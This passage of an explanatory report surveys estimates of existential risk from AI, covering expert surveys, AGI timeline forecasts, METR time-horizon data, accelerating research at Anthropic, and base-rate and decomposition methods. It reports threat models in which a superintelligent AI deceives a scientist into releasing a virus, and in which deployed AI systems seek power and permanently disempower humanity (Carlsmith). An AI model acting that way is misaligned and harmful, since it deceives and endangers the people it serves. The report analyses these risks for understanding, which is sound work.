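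The doubling of the median exaggerates how far opinion moved. Across the three versions of the question in 2023, about 47% of respondents had already put the probability at 10% or more. That share only had to grow by about four percentage points to move the median from 5% to 10%.

Most respondents agreed that the risk is not negligible. The lower quartile was 1%, which means that about three-quarters of them gave at least a 1% chance of extinction or something comparable. They disagreed widely about the size of the risk. Hanania goes further and concludes from this spread that the field cannot agree on anything, which leaves an outsider with no consensus to trust.

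AI researchers worry about other risks more than extinction. In the 2024 round, 83% said that the spread of false information deserves substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, while 46% and 43% said the same of two scenarios in which a powerful AI has the wrong goals. Portfolio also mentions a separate survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which 3% named existential risk as their main concern when they could write in any answer.

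Some respondents may give human extinction a 10% chance without putting it at the top of the list because the general question has no time limit and they think the danger lies far in the future. Others may have given a number without treating it as a serious prediction.

The respondents also disagreed about how fast AI should develop. About 34% would have felt most optimistic with faster progress over the next five years, 34% with slower progress and 29% with the current speed. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported another survey, in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Opinion may have shifted in the two years between the surveys, but they used different questions.

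### Does the wording produce the numbers?

Some critics suspect that people who answer 5% mean a far smaller chance. AI Impacts discusses an experiment that supports this suspicion. The XPT's organisers gave members of the public examples of unlikely events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". The resulting estimates of extinction risk were almost a million times lower than those from people who answered in the usual way.

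AI Impacts replies that someone who believed the risk was 0.0001% and wanted to enter a whole number would choose 0% or 1%, not 5%. Many respondents also gave 10% or 50%, and it would be strange if all of them meant a tiny chance. AI Impacts knows of only one study that has found the effect, and its participants had less mathematical training than AI researchers. Respondents who had thought a lot about the social effects of very advanced AI gave estimates similar to or somewhat higher than those of other respondents.

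These replies make it unlikely that most respondents meant a tiny probability, but they do not show that the format has no influence. AI Impacts points to the similar medians across its four questions, but all four require answers in percentages and none includes examples of rare events, so they do not test the change that had such a large effect in the experiment. The answers of respondents who have thought most about AI are also hard to interpret, because people who already fear AI have more reason to think about it.

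### Who does not answer?

In 2023, 85% of the people AI Impacts contacted did not take part. Commenting on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), a summary by Grace, the head of AI Impacts, a reader objected that many researchers are not very concerned about AI risk and may not have opened the survey. If so, the published median would be too high.

AI Impacts argues that the response rate is normal. An analysis of 199 surveys found a median rate of 26%, and the expected rate for surveys with more than 20,000 invitations was around 10%. A 2025 survey of AI researchers with a similar method got only 4%. However, a sample can still be biased even if the response rate is normal.

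AI Impacts has better evidence from how people behaved after opening the survey. About 95% of those who answered at least one question finished it, so very few left when they reached the questions about extinction. Around 15% of the people who looked at the questions left without answering any. They could see only the first three pages, and extinction first comes up on the third.

The median was also 5% among respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. So AI safety enthusiasts cannot explain the 5% figure, even if they took part more often than others.

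AI Impacts found some differences between groups. Women took part at about two-thirds of the average rate and expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad, but they made up only around a tenth of the people invited. Researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates also took part less often, and they gave higher estimates of the risk. Correcting for their lower participation would raise the survey's overall risk estimate.

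The results could still be biased if researchers who have considered the risk and dismissed it refuse to answer surveys about it. In 2024, AI Impacts gave people who declined a way to explain why, and only 12 did. Two of them said they wanted to avoid effects they expected such research to have, such as drawing attention away from present-day problems. Twelve replies from nearly 20,000 invitations are too few to show much about how common this motive is.

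*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* describes a 2019 survey of researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two conferences the ESPAI also covered. About 20% of those invited took part, and their median probability for an "extremely bad" outcome from HLMI was 2%. The ESPAI's median on almost the same question was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The difference could come from who answered, small differences between the surveys or chance, but it suggests that the exact figure of 5% is unreliable.

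### Can AI researchers forecast?

AI Impacts largely accepts the objection that AI researchers have no special skill in forecasting. Its 2023 paper describes the respondents as experts in AI research but not in predicting the future of AI. Their answers to many questions differ so much that most of the answers must be far from correct. They also give dates for human-level AI that shift by decades when they are asked about occupations instead of tasks.

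The paper replies that the average of many unreliable guesses can still be fairly accurate. Averaging helps when the errors cancel out, but it doesn't correct a mistake that researchers share, for instance because they have all read the same arguments or worked with the same kind of system.

AI Impacts also gives two reasons to ask researchers even if their forecasts are unreliable. Governments already rely on guesses about AI's future when they decide whether to regulate it, and the guesses of well-informed people may be better than unstated ones. Before the surveys, many people also assumed that nobody working in AI worried about extinction, and the answers show that this is false, however accurate the forecasts are. Concluding that the risk really is 5% or 10% would require trusting the researchers' forecasting skill, and the XPT's superforecasters gave a far lower figure for extinction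 from AI, 0.38% by 2100.

### The Delphi study

The 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* answered questions about much smaller disasters. It was a Delphi study, in which the experts answered the same questions over three rounds in late 2025 and could revise their views after seeing the group's answers.

The study's threshold for a catastrophe is 1 million deaths or $100 billion in losses, which is far less severe than extinction. A million people is about one in 8,300 of the world's population, and an event could meet the financial threshold without killing anyone. The experts expected the most severe harms to come from dangerous AI capabilities, competition between developers, weapons and cyberattacks, the centralisation of power, and false information. Some of these could severely damage an economy without threatening humanity's survival.

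Journalists can easily confuse these results with estimates of extinction. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* presents the study as less alarming than Hinton's 10% estimate for extinction, and reduces it to a single 10% chance of catastrophic harm. But the experts gave each of 18 risks a more than 10% chance of causing such harm within five years. If the risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. The combined figure is probably lower because the risks overlap. For example, a cyberattack by an AI system could count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities.

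The experts considered AI users and the general public the most vulnerable to these risks, but assigned most of the responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* defines responsibility as a combination of an actor's duty to lead, its ability to reduce the risk and its part in causing the harm.

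### Public statements in September 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a very large body of data. In posts reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he wrote that the people who build AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that senior staff express fears in private that they play down in the press.

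Other researchers then gave their own estimates. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects several of them. The table also includes Coxon's statement and Geoffrey Hinton's to the BBC.

| Person | Chance that AI causes extinction | Period | Stated condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacob Coxon, formerly of OpenAI and Anthropic | "Could" happen, no figure | By the end of the decade | None |
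| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | More than 10% | Within ten years | None |
| Geoffrey Hinton, deep learning pioneer | 10% is "not an unreasonable estimate" | Within ten years | None |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | About 50% | None given | None |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | 70% (as reported) | Within three years | No regulation or coordinated slowdown |

Hubinger's estimate is much more pessimistic than the ESPAI's 2024 median, though the two numbers are close. His covers only the death of all humans within ten years, while the survey question also covers permanent disempowerment and has no time limit. Financial Express notes that he was giving his personal view, not Anthropic's position. He said researchers don't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and are not clearly on track to find one.

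A small change in the period can greatly change what such a statement means. The summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) gives a more than 10% chance "this decade", but the article correctly gives Hubinger's period as the next decade. A 10% risk over the four years to 2030 would be 2.6% a year, compared with 1.05% a year over ten years.

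Williams's estimate corresponds to a risk of 33% a year, about thirty times the annual risk implied by 10% over ten years. But he assumed that governments do not regulate AI and that companies do not agree to slow down, so his estimate without these assumptions may be much lower. Irving's 50% cannot be converted into an annual risk because he did not specify a period.

Other warnings did not include a probability. Chivers (2026) quotes Paul Christiano as seeing "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control very soon (*Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, told Scripps News that he thinks the most likely outcome is that literally everyone dies (*How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*).

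Scripps News also interviewed sceptics. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objected that the predictions contain too little detail to be proved or disproved, as scientific claims must be. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University who also has a doctorate in microbiology, doubted that an AI could easily create a virus that could wipe out humanity. He said the components of a virus have to come together in the right order and under the right conditions, and one mistake can ruin the result. If this were easy, he said, designing drugs would be easy too.

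Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project thinks an AI wouldn't need to do the lab work itself. People already ask AI systems which experiments to run, and a much more intelligent system could trick someone into making and releasing a virus. Soares suggested that an AI could use an automated lab instead. Neither reply fully answers Xing, because a deceived scientist or an automated lab would face the same biological difficulties. Xing disagrees with them mainly about how much a superintelligent system could work out in advance. Xing's objection also applies to only one of the possible routes to extinction.

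It is hard to tell how typical these statements are of researchers at the leading companies. People with strong fears have more reason to speak publicly, and Coxon's account of what his colleagues believe is second-hand. The ESPAI doesn't resolve this uncertainty, because it probably includes too few of these researchers and its latest answers date from December 2024, before the AI advances of 2025 and 2026.

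### The same question put to language models

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, November 2026) reports the answers of 241 language models from 33 developers to the ESPAI question. Kauk asked each model five times at its default settings and averaged its answers. The overall estimate of 10% is twice the median answer of the 1,321 researchers who answered the general question in 2023, and equal to the 2024 median.

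Kauk does not treat these answers as independent judgements. The models' training data probably includes published expert polls, so a model may repeat numbers that people have given. Developers also influence the answers by training models to respond in ways the developers consider appropriate. The 241 models average about seven per developer, so many probably share both their data and this later training. Their agreement is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement among 241 people who had each examined the question separately.

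## When do forecasters expect transformative AI?

Published forecasts for AI that can do most human intellectual work range from 2027 to about 2050. Forecasters usually predict when AI will reach a particular level of ability, and that level differs between forecasters. Few give a date for transformative AI itself.

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* reports an early survey that Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran in 2012 and 2013. They asked when a machine would be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person, assuming that science continued without major disruption. They received 170 replies, mostly from AI researchers. The median respondent gave a 50% chance by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2075.

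The ESPAI's 50% year for HLMI was 2060 in the 2022 round, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that almost all its questions were identical to those in the 2022 round, so new wording cannot explain why the date moved 13 years earlier. The 2024 round's date is close to Müller and Bostrom's 2040, but it was only 18 years away, compared with 27 years for theirs in 2013. The ESPAI's HLMI is also a more demanding standard than theirs, since it covers every task and requires machines to be cheaper than people.

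### Current forecasts

Every month, the Forecasting Research Institute surveys the LEAP panel, made up of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and forecasters with strong records. It also asks members of the public the same questions, and it repeats some questions to track changes in opinion. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times raised their expectations of AI's effect on society by 2040.

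LEAP asks its panellists how likely it is that more than half of them will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and in what year this would happen if it does. The experts consider it 80% likely, and their median year, assuming it happens, is 2050. On the same assumption, the Forecasting Research Institute reports expert medians of a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying by 80% gives unconditional chances of about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The unconditional chance reaches 50% in about 2057, seven years after the 2050 date that people usually quote.

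The panel also made a forecast close to one of transformative AI itself. Panellists divided their probability among the levels of the Technological Richter Scale, on which the writer Nate Silver ranks technologies by their effect on society. Electricity is at Level 8, agriculture at Level 9 and the rise of humans at Level 10. On average, experts gave a 35% chance that AI will reach Level 9 or 10 by 2040, and superforecasters gave 31.5%. If the industrial revolution also belongs at Level 9, these are estimates of the chance of transformative AI by 2040. The experts' figure is well above the 20% chance they gave for AGI by 2039, perhaps because some expect AI to transform society before it meets LEAP's strict definition of AGI.

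Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts, has two long-running questions about when general AI will arrive. To count as "weakly general AI", a single system must pass a Turing test, a language test and a school mathematics exam, and learn to play an old video game. The requirements for the "first general AI system" include passing a harder Turing test and assembling a model car. The dates in the table come from Metaculus's list of AGI questions as of July 2026.

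The AI Futures Project, known for the scenario *AI 2027*, gives the earliest dates. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts two milestones. The first is a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), which exists roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. The second is Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work.

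| Forecast | What must exist | Date | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | Machine that does most professions as well as a typical person | 50% by 2040 | No major disruption to science |
| ESPAI, 2023 | HLMI | 50% by 2047 | No major disruption to science |
| ESPAI, 2024 | HLMI | 50% by 2042 | No major disruption to science |
| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050 | AGI arrives before 2100 (80% likely) |
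| LEAP superforecasters, spring 2026 | As above | Median 2047 | AGI arrives before 2100 (80% likely) |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 | None stated |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "First general AI system" | October 2032 | None stated |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | SAR | Likely in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | TED-AI | 35–65% before 2028 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |

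Definitions explain only part of the spread. HLMI has to do physical work and LEAP's AGI doesn't, so AGI should arrive first. But LEAP's date is later than the ESPAI's latest one. LEAP's panellists also answered more than a year after the ESPAI's respondents and had seen more progress, so the two groups probably hold different views.

The AI Futures Project's dates also use evidence that the others did not have. Its members changed their forecasts sharply in November 2026 after METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reported on the pace of research at Anthropic. Eli Lifland's median for SAR moved from about 2030 to 2027. The AI blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with moving the forecast earlier but puts the chance of SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He would be surprised if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028, assuming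 that nobody slows development.

### Why the ESPAI gives a later date for all occupations

The ESPAI's 50% year for the automation of all occupations was 69 years later than its 50% year for HLMI in the 2023 round, and 56 years later in the 2024 round, even though machines that could do every task would seem to leave no occupation for people.

AI Impacts assigns the two questions to respondents at random, so the groups should have similar opinions about AI, and the gap must come mainly from the questions. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* notes that, besides using different definitions, AI Impacts tells only the HLMI group to assume that science continues without major disruption. The group asked about occupations may therefore allow for wars and other setbacks, though they would have to expect very long setbacks to add half a century to their forecasts.

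The other difference is that before respondents give a date for all occupations, they estimate when machines will be able to do several specific jobs and name an occupation they expect to be among the last. Someone who has just pictured the hardest job to automate may well give a later date than someone who has considered "every task" in the abstract. An occupation may also seem to involve more than its tasks, such as being responsible for mistakes or earning a client's trust. Respondents may think about when employers would replace people, even though AI Impacts asks only what is feasible.

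None of these explanations is established, but the gap means that researchers with similar opinions can give dates half a century apart for what may be the same event. The 2042 figure is therefore less reliable than its frequent use suggests.

### Extrapolating a trend

Forecasters can also measure how fast AI is improving and extend the trend. Some have used biological quantities, such as the brain's computing power, as the target. Recent forecasts often start from METR's time horizon, which measures an AI system's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete.

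METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR has over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most of them, it pays skilled professionals to do the task and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each AI system on every task six times and fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the human time. A curve of this kind can be written as:

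P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the system's 50% time horizon, and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%. The 80% time horizon is the shorter task length at which the chance on the same curve is 80%.

The time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people. The AI usually works for a fraction of that time. Success rates vary among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that the system has an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

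The horizon of leading models doubles at roughly regular intervals. METR originally estimated that it doubled every seven months. In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated that the doubling time since 2023 was 131 days, or a little over four months. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) assumed a doubling time between 4 and 4.5 months.

A projection also needs a starting point and a target. If the current horizon is h, the target is H and the doubling time is d, then:

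time to target = d × log₂(H/h)

In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which had an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. One possible target is an 80% horizon of one year of human work, or about 2,000 hours. In its April update, the AI Futures Project used this as the requirement for an Automated Coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Getting there from 3.1 hours requires about 9.3 doublings, which would take 37 months at four months per doubling or 65 months at seven.

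| Target at 80% success | Doublings needed | Date if doubling takes 4 months | Date if doubling takes 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month of work (167 hours) | 5.8 | April 2028 | September 2029 |
| One year of work (2,000 hours) | 9.3 | June 2029 | October 2031 |
| Three years of work (6,000 hours) | 10.9 | December 2029 | September 2032 |

The slower rate delays the one-year target by more than two years. The choice of target also matters, and nobody knows which horizon an Automated Coder would need. Before April, the AI Futures Project used a three-year horizon. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) called this uncertainty a huge weakness of the method and doubted whether any finite horizon corresponds to the milestone. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers' work.

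The growth rate may also change. METR compared several curves on data up to March 2025 and found that steady doubling fitted much better than the alternatives. *METR Time Horizons*, a blog post on the January update, estimates that horizons have recently grown about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. Its author expects growth to slow again in 2026 or 2027, because companies cannot keep increasing spending on reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) so quickly for much longer. They have been able to do so because it started as a small part of their computing budget. Lifland and colleagues note that other forecasters expect the doublings to come faster and faster.

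### Why the latest measurements are unreliable

On the day METR added Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. To locate a system's limit, METR needs tasks that the system often fails, and it has too few long ones. If a system completes nearly all the tasks, its limit could be slightly or far above the longest one.

With so few informative tasks, the results depend more on how METR analyses the data. METR (2026) found a mistake in its statistical model in March, and correcting it lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. New tasks can also change the trend. When METR replaced its set of tasks in January, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55%, and those of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%.

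A 20% error in the starting point moves the projected dates by only one to two months. A more serious concern is that the tasks may not resemble real work. METR's tasks are self-contained and a computer can score them, while most jobs involve other people and unclear measures of success. AI systems do worse on messier tasks. The human times are also for people new to the project, so a two-hour task may take an experienced employee much less time. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* argued in 2025 that many readers had wrongly taken METR's trend as confirmation that AGI would come within five years.

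Companies have since published data on their own use of AI. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates from these data that AI systems reach an 80% success rate only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He adjusted the OpenAI figure upward to account for ambiguous or impossible tasks. Horizons extrapolated from METR's benchmark are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. METR's use of people new to the work was thought to explain up to a tenfold gap, which leaves a factor of three or four unexplained.

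If the one-year projection starts from 16 minutes in October 2026, it needs 12.9 doublings, and the dates become early 2031 and April 2034. Even these may be too early, since Naam also finds that OpenAI's figure rose much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend predicts, but four months is a short time to measure a trend.

### Does AI research speed itself up?

The main dispute about dates is whether AI will speed up its own development. AI systems already write code and run experiments at the companies that build them. If this work leads to better systems, which then do the work faster, progress could keep accelerating without any increase in human effort. People in the field call this recursive self-improvement.

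Suppose that AI research now moves at twice its old pace. If it stays at that speed, ten years' worth of progress at the old pace will take five years. If the speed instead doubles again after each further year's worth of progress, the first year's worth will take six months, the second three months, and all ten just under a year. Whether the speed will keep rising is a separate question from whether AI has already made research faster, and it depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find and whether researchers run short of something that AI cannot supply, such as computing power for experiments.

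The most important evidence that research has become faster is METR's November report. METR examined Anthropic's data from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, and said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Scores on Anthropic's own capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Zvi's post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* includes long extracts from the report.

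METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though with great uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It also saw no major obstacle to further progress in the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in this conclusion, and its view of the possible obstacles changed several times during the investigation.

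In informal polls, Anthropic's employees reported much larger effects, saying on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR gave these answers very little weight, because employees had put little effort into them and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company as much. METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic in May for relying on a staff survey in a risk report, citing the small sample, the framing of the questions and earlier research on how badly people judge such effects.

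Outsiders cannot check most of METR's reasoning because Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence that METR considered most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. Mother Jones reports that some critics doubt METR's independence because its access depends on Anthropic's cooperation.

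There are also other explanations for the acceleration. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. This doesn't directly contradict METR, which ruled out only training compute, because companies can also spend more on staff, data and experiments. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its competitors, which is usually easier than advancing the frontier. METR itself notes that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent rate look more impressive than it is.

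Epoch AI, a research institute, found an earlier acceleration on several measures. It seems to have begun in 2024 with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A new training method can speed up progress without any feedback loop, and the gain may be temporary. Epoch AI cautions that the acceleration may not extend to tasks whose answers are hard to verify, and METR gives the same caution about Anthropic's index.

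Naam's figures for Google and OpenAI measure whether AI can finish a piece of work alone, so they do not necessarily conflict with METR's findings. Anthropic's staff told METR that the gains come mainly from AI assisting researchers, and McCandlish says METR concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself. A system that fails most hour-long tasks can still save a researcher many hours a week. Naam's figures are therefore stronger evidence against a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 than against the claim that research is already faster.

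Lifland and colleagues use several methods, most of which give dates in 2027. They estimate that AI alone has sped up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. A simple extrapolation of AI's "research taste", its ability to judge which ideas are worth trying, gives July or September 2027 even without further acceleration. Extrapolating Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI has automated gives late 2027, and extrapolating employees' reports of their own productivity gives mid-2028. The project's full model, restricted to cases that match METR's estimate, gives a median of February 2027.

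These results support one another less than they seem to, because they all rely heavily on data from Anthropic. The full model is a particularly weak guide here. In August, even its most aggressive version gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7 times by November, and Lifland and colleagues have not been able to explain why it was wrong. The error is still a reason to take early dates more seriously. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) provides another reason, finding that most forecasters had expected slower progress than occurred over the previous 18 months.

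The published evidence supports the claim that progress has accelerated at one company and that AI is likely a major cause. There is much less evidence on whether this acceleration will lead to further acceleration. A forecaster who accepts METR's estimate in full could still expect the pace of progress to level off at twice the old rate. That would make most of the dates in the table earlier, but it would not make 2027 the most likely year for AI to replace researchers.

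### How the date affects the risk

Estimates of existential risk from AI depend partly on when transformative AI arrives. Leaving aside any danger from weaker systems, the risk by 2050 is the probability that transformative AI arrives by then, multiplied by the probability that it causes an existential catastrophe by 2050 if it does arrive by then.

Forecasts by LEAP's experts imply a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. If the chance of catastrophe if AGI arrives were 10%, a figure chosen only for illustration, the risk by 2050 would be 40% × 10%, or 4%.

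A single conditional figure hides the fact that the danger may depend on when AGI arrives. An early arrival would leave less time to learn how to control it, and more time before 2050 for something to go wrong. Suppose that the chance of catastrophe is 15% if AGI arrives by 2039 and 5% if it arrives between then and 2050. LEAP's experts give each period about a 20% chance:

(20% × 15%) + (20% × 5%) = 3% + 1% = 4%

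The total is the same, but three-quarters of the risk now comes from an early arrival. If the whole 40% fell before 2039, the risk would rise to 6%, although AGI would be no more likely to arrive by 2050.

Someone persuaded by the AI Futures Project might instead give a 90% chance of arrival by 2039 and a 5% chance of arrival between then and 2050. With the same conditional risks, the total is 13.5% + 0.25%, or about 14%. Changing only the dates therefore makes the estimate three and a half times as high. Different timelines don't explain all the disagreement about AI risk, however, since the XPT's AI experts and superforecasters still differed by a factor of six when both assumed AGI by 2070.

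## How are the estimates made?

The 10% conditional risk in the calculation of AI risk by 2050 was chosen only for illustration. To make a real estimate, researchers can count how often similar events have happened, break the catastrophe into steps, ask people for their judgement, or combine the answers of many people.

Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, reviewed 67 published claims about 13 kinds of hazard. They used their own informal judgement to rate ten methods on rigour, handling of uncertainty, accessibility to small research groups, and usefulness for policy and communication. The table gives six of these ratings.

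| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historical frequencies and simple models | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Fault trees | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| One person's judgement | Low to medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Opinion surveys | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Structured questioning of experts | Medium to high | Medium | Low | Medium |
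| Prediction markets | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |

The more rigorous methods tend to be harder to carry out. About 45% of the sources in the review, including every source on AI, relied at least partly on somebody's opinion, without direct reference to a model, data or an argument.

### Base rates

A base rate is how often events of a given kind have happened in the past. Researchers have used base rates to estimate the risk from asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes and solar storms. The risk of nuclear war is harder to estimate this way, because no country has used nuclear weapons in war since August 1945, and a base rate of zero would imply that no country ever will.

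Laplace's rule, named after the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, avoids that conclusion. If an event has happened s times in n trials, the rule puts the chance that it happens in the next trial at:

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

There was no nuclear war in the 81 years to August 2026, so Laplace's rule of succession gives a probability of (0 + 1) / (81 + 2), or about 1.2% a year.

The rule assumes that, before anyone looks at the record, every annual probability p between 0 and 100% is equally likely. The chance of 81 peaceful years is (1 − p)^81, so a high p fits the record badly and loses almost all its weight. The weighted average of the values of p is then:

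∫ p(1 − p)^81 dp / ∫ (1 − p)^81 dp = 1/83

The effect is the same as adding two imaginary years to the record, one with a nuclear war and one without. Since the real record contains no nuclear war, the 1 in the numerator comes entirely from this assumption. Other reasonable assumptions give different estimates.

| Rule | Calculation | Annual chance |
|---|---|---|
| Observed frequency | 0/81 | 0% |
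| Jeffreys's rule, which adds half an event and one year | 0.5/82 | 0.6% |
| Laplace's rule | 1/83 | 1.2% |
| Laplace's rule, including the year to August 1945 | 2/84 | 2.4% |

The differences remain large over longer periods. Laplace's rule gives a 47% chance of nuclear war by August 2100, and Jeffreys's rule gives 28%. (The first figure is lower than a constant 1.2% a year would produce, because the rule reduces the annual chance after each further year of peace.)

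Both rules also treat all years alike. The year of the Cuban missile crisis, 1962, counts as one more year of peace, and changes in the number of nuclear states and the size of their arsenals don't affect the estimates. Beard and colleagues discuss Gordon Woo's proposal to include near misses. If asteroids of a certain size had a 0.4% chance of hitting the Earth each year, a hundred years of data would most likely contain no impact, but observers could still learn from the asteroids that passed close by. Using near misses for nuclear war requires someone to judge how close each crisis came to war.

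These figures give the chance of any use of nuclear weapons in war, even a single bomb, not the chance of extinction. An estimate of existential risk also needs the chance that such a war ends in existential catastrophe. Laplace's rule gives a 55% chance of nuclear war over a century, and Ord estimates a 0.1% chance of existential catastrophe from nuclear war. If both are right, the chance of existential catastrophe given a nuclear war is only about 1 in 550.

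No historical record can supply this second number. *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's reply to the review, makes the same point about all the most severe catastrophes. Researchers rely on opinion instead. Aird's database includes a model in which David Denkenberger multiplied the annual probability of a full-scale nuclear war by the harm it would do to humanity's long-term potential. To estimate the harm, he surveyed 31 researchers and received seven answers, including his own. His model gives an expected loss of about 0.29% of that potential per year. Anders Sandberg adapted the model and got 0.051%.

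A typical mistake in using base rates is to treat the result as objective because it starts from data. Beard and colleagues describe two estimates of the chance that research on modified influenza viruses causes a pandemic, one by Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby and the other by the virologist Ron Fouchier. Both combined the chance of a laboratory infection with the chance that biosecurity then fails, yet their results differ by a factor of more than ten million. One reason estimates based on the same history can differ so much is that laboratory safety has improved, so each person has to decide how much weight to give older accidents.

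### Decomposition

The influenza estimates are simple examples of decomposition, the method of multiplying conditional steps that Fodor used for pandemics and AI.

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) applied this method to AI in much more detail. His argument is about what he calls APS systems (advanced, planning, strategically aware). They outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or military strategy. They also make and carry out plans, and they understand what they could do with power over people. His six premises all refer to the period before 2070.

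| Premise | Probability if the earlier premises are true | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Safe ones are much harder to build than ones that would seek power in unintended ways but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
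| 5. This grows into the permanent disempowerment of nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith based the first figure on his own forecast of AI progress. He thought incentives were likely because the ability to plan would be useful for many tasks, though companies might manage with collections of specialised systems. He found premise 3 much harder to judge. A system that would not seek power under any circumstances seems very difficult to build, but developers only need one that behaves well in the circumstances it meets. Ordinary testing should also reveal many faults before release.

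For premise 4 to be true, people must also have failed to respond adequately to smaller accidents. Carlsmith considered this fairly likely because less responsible developers would go ahead and pressure the others to follow. He was less confident about premise 5 because $1 trillion in damage, about six times that of Hurricane Katrina, is still very far from the loss of all human control.

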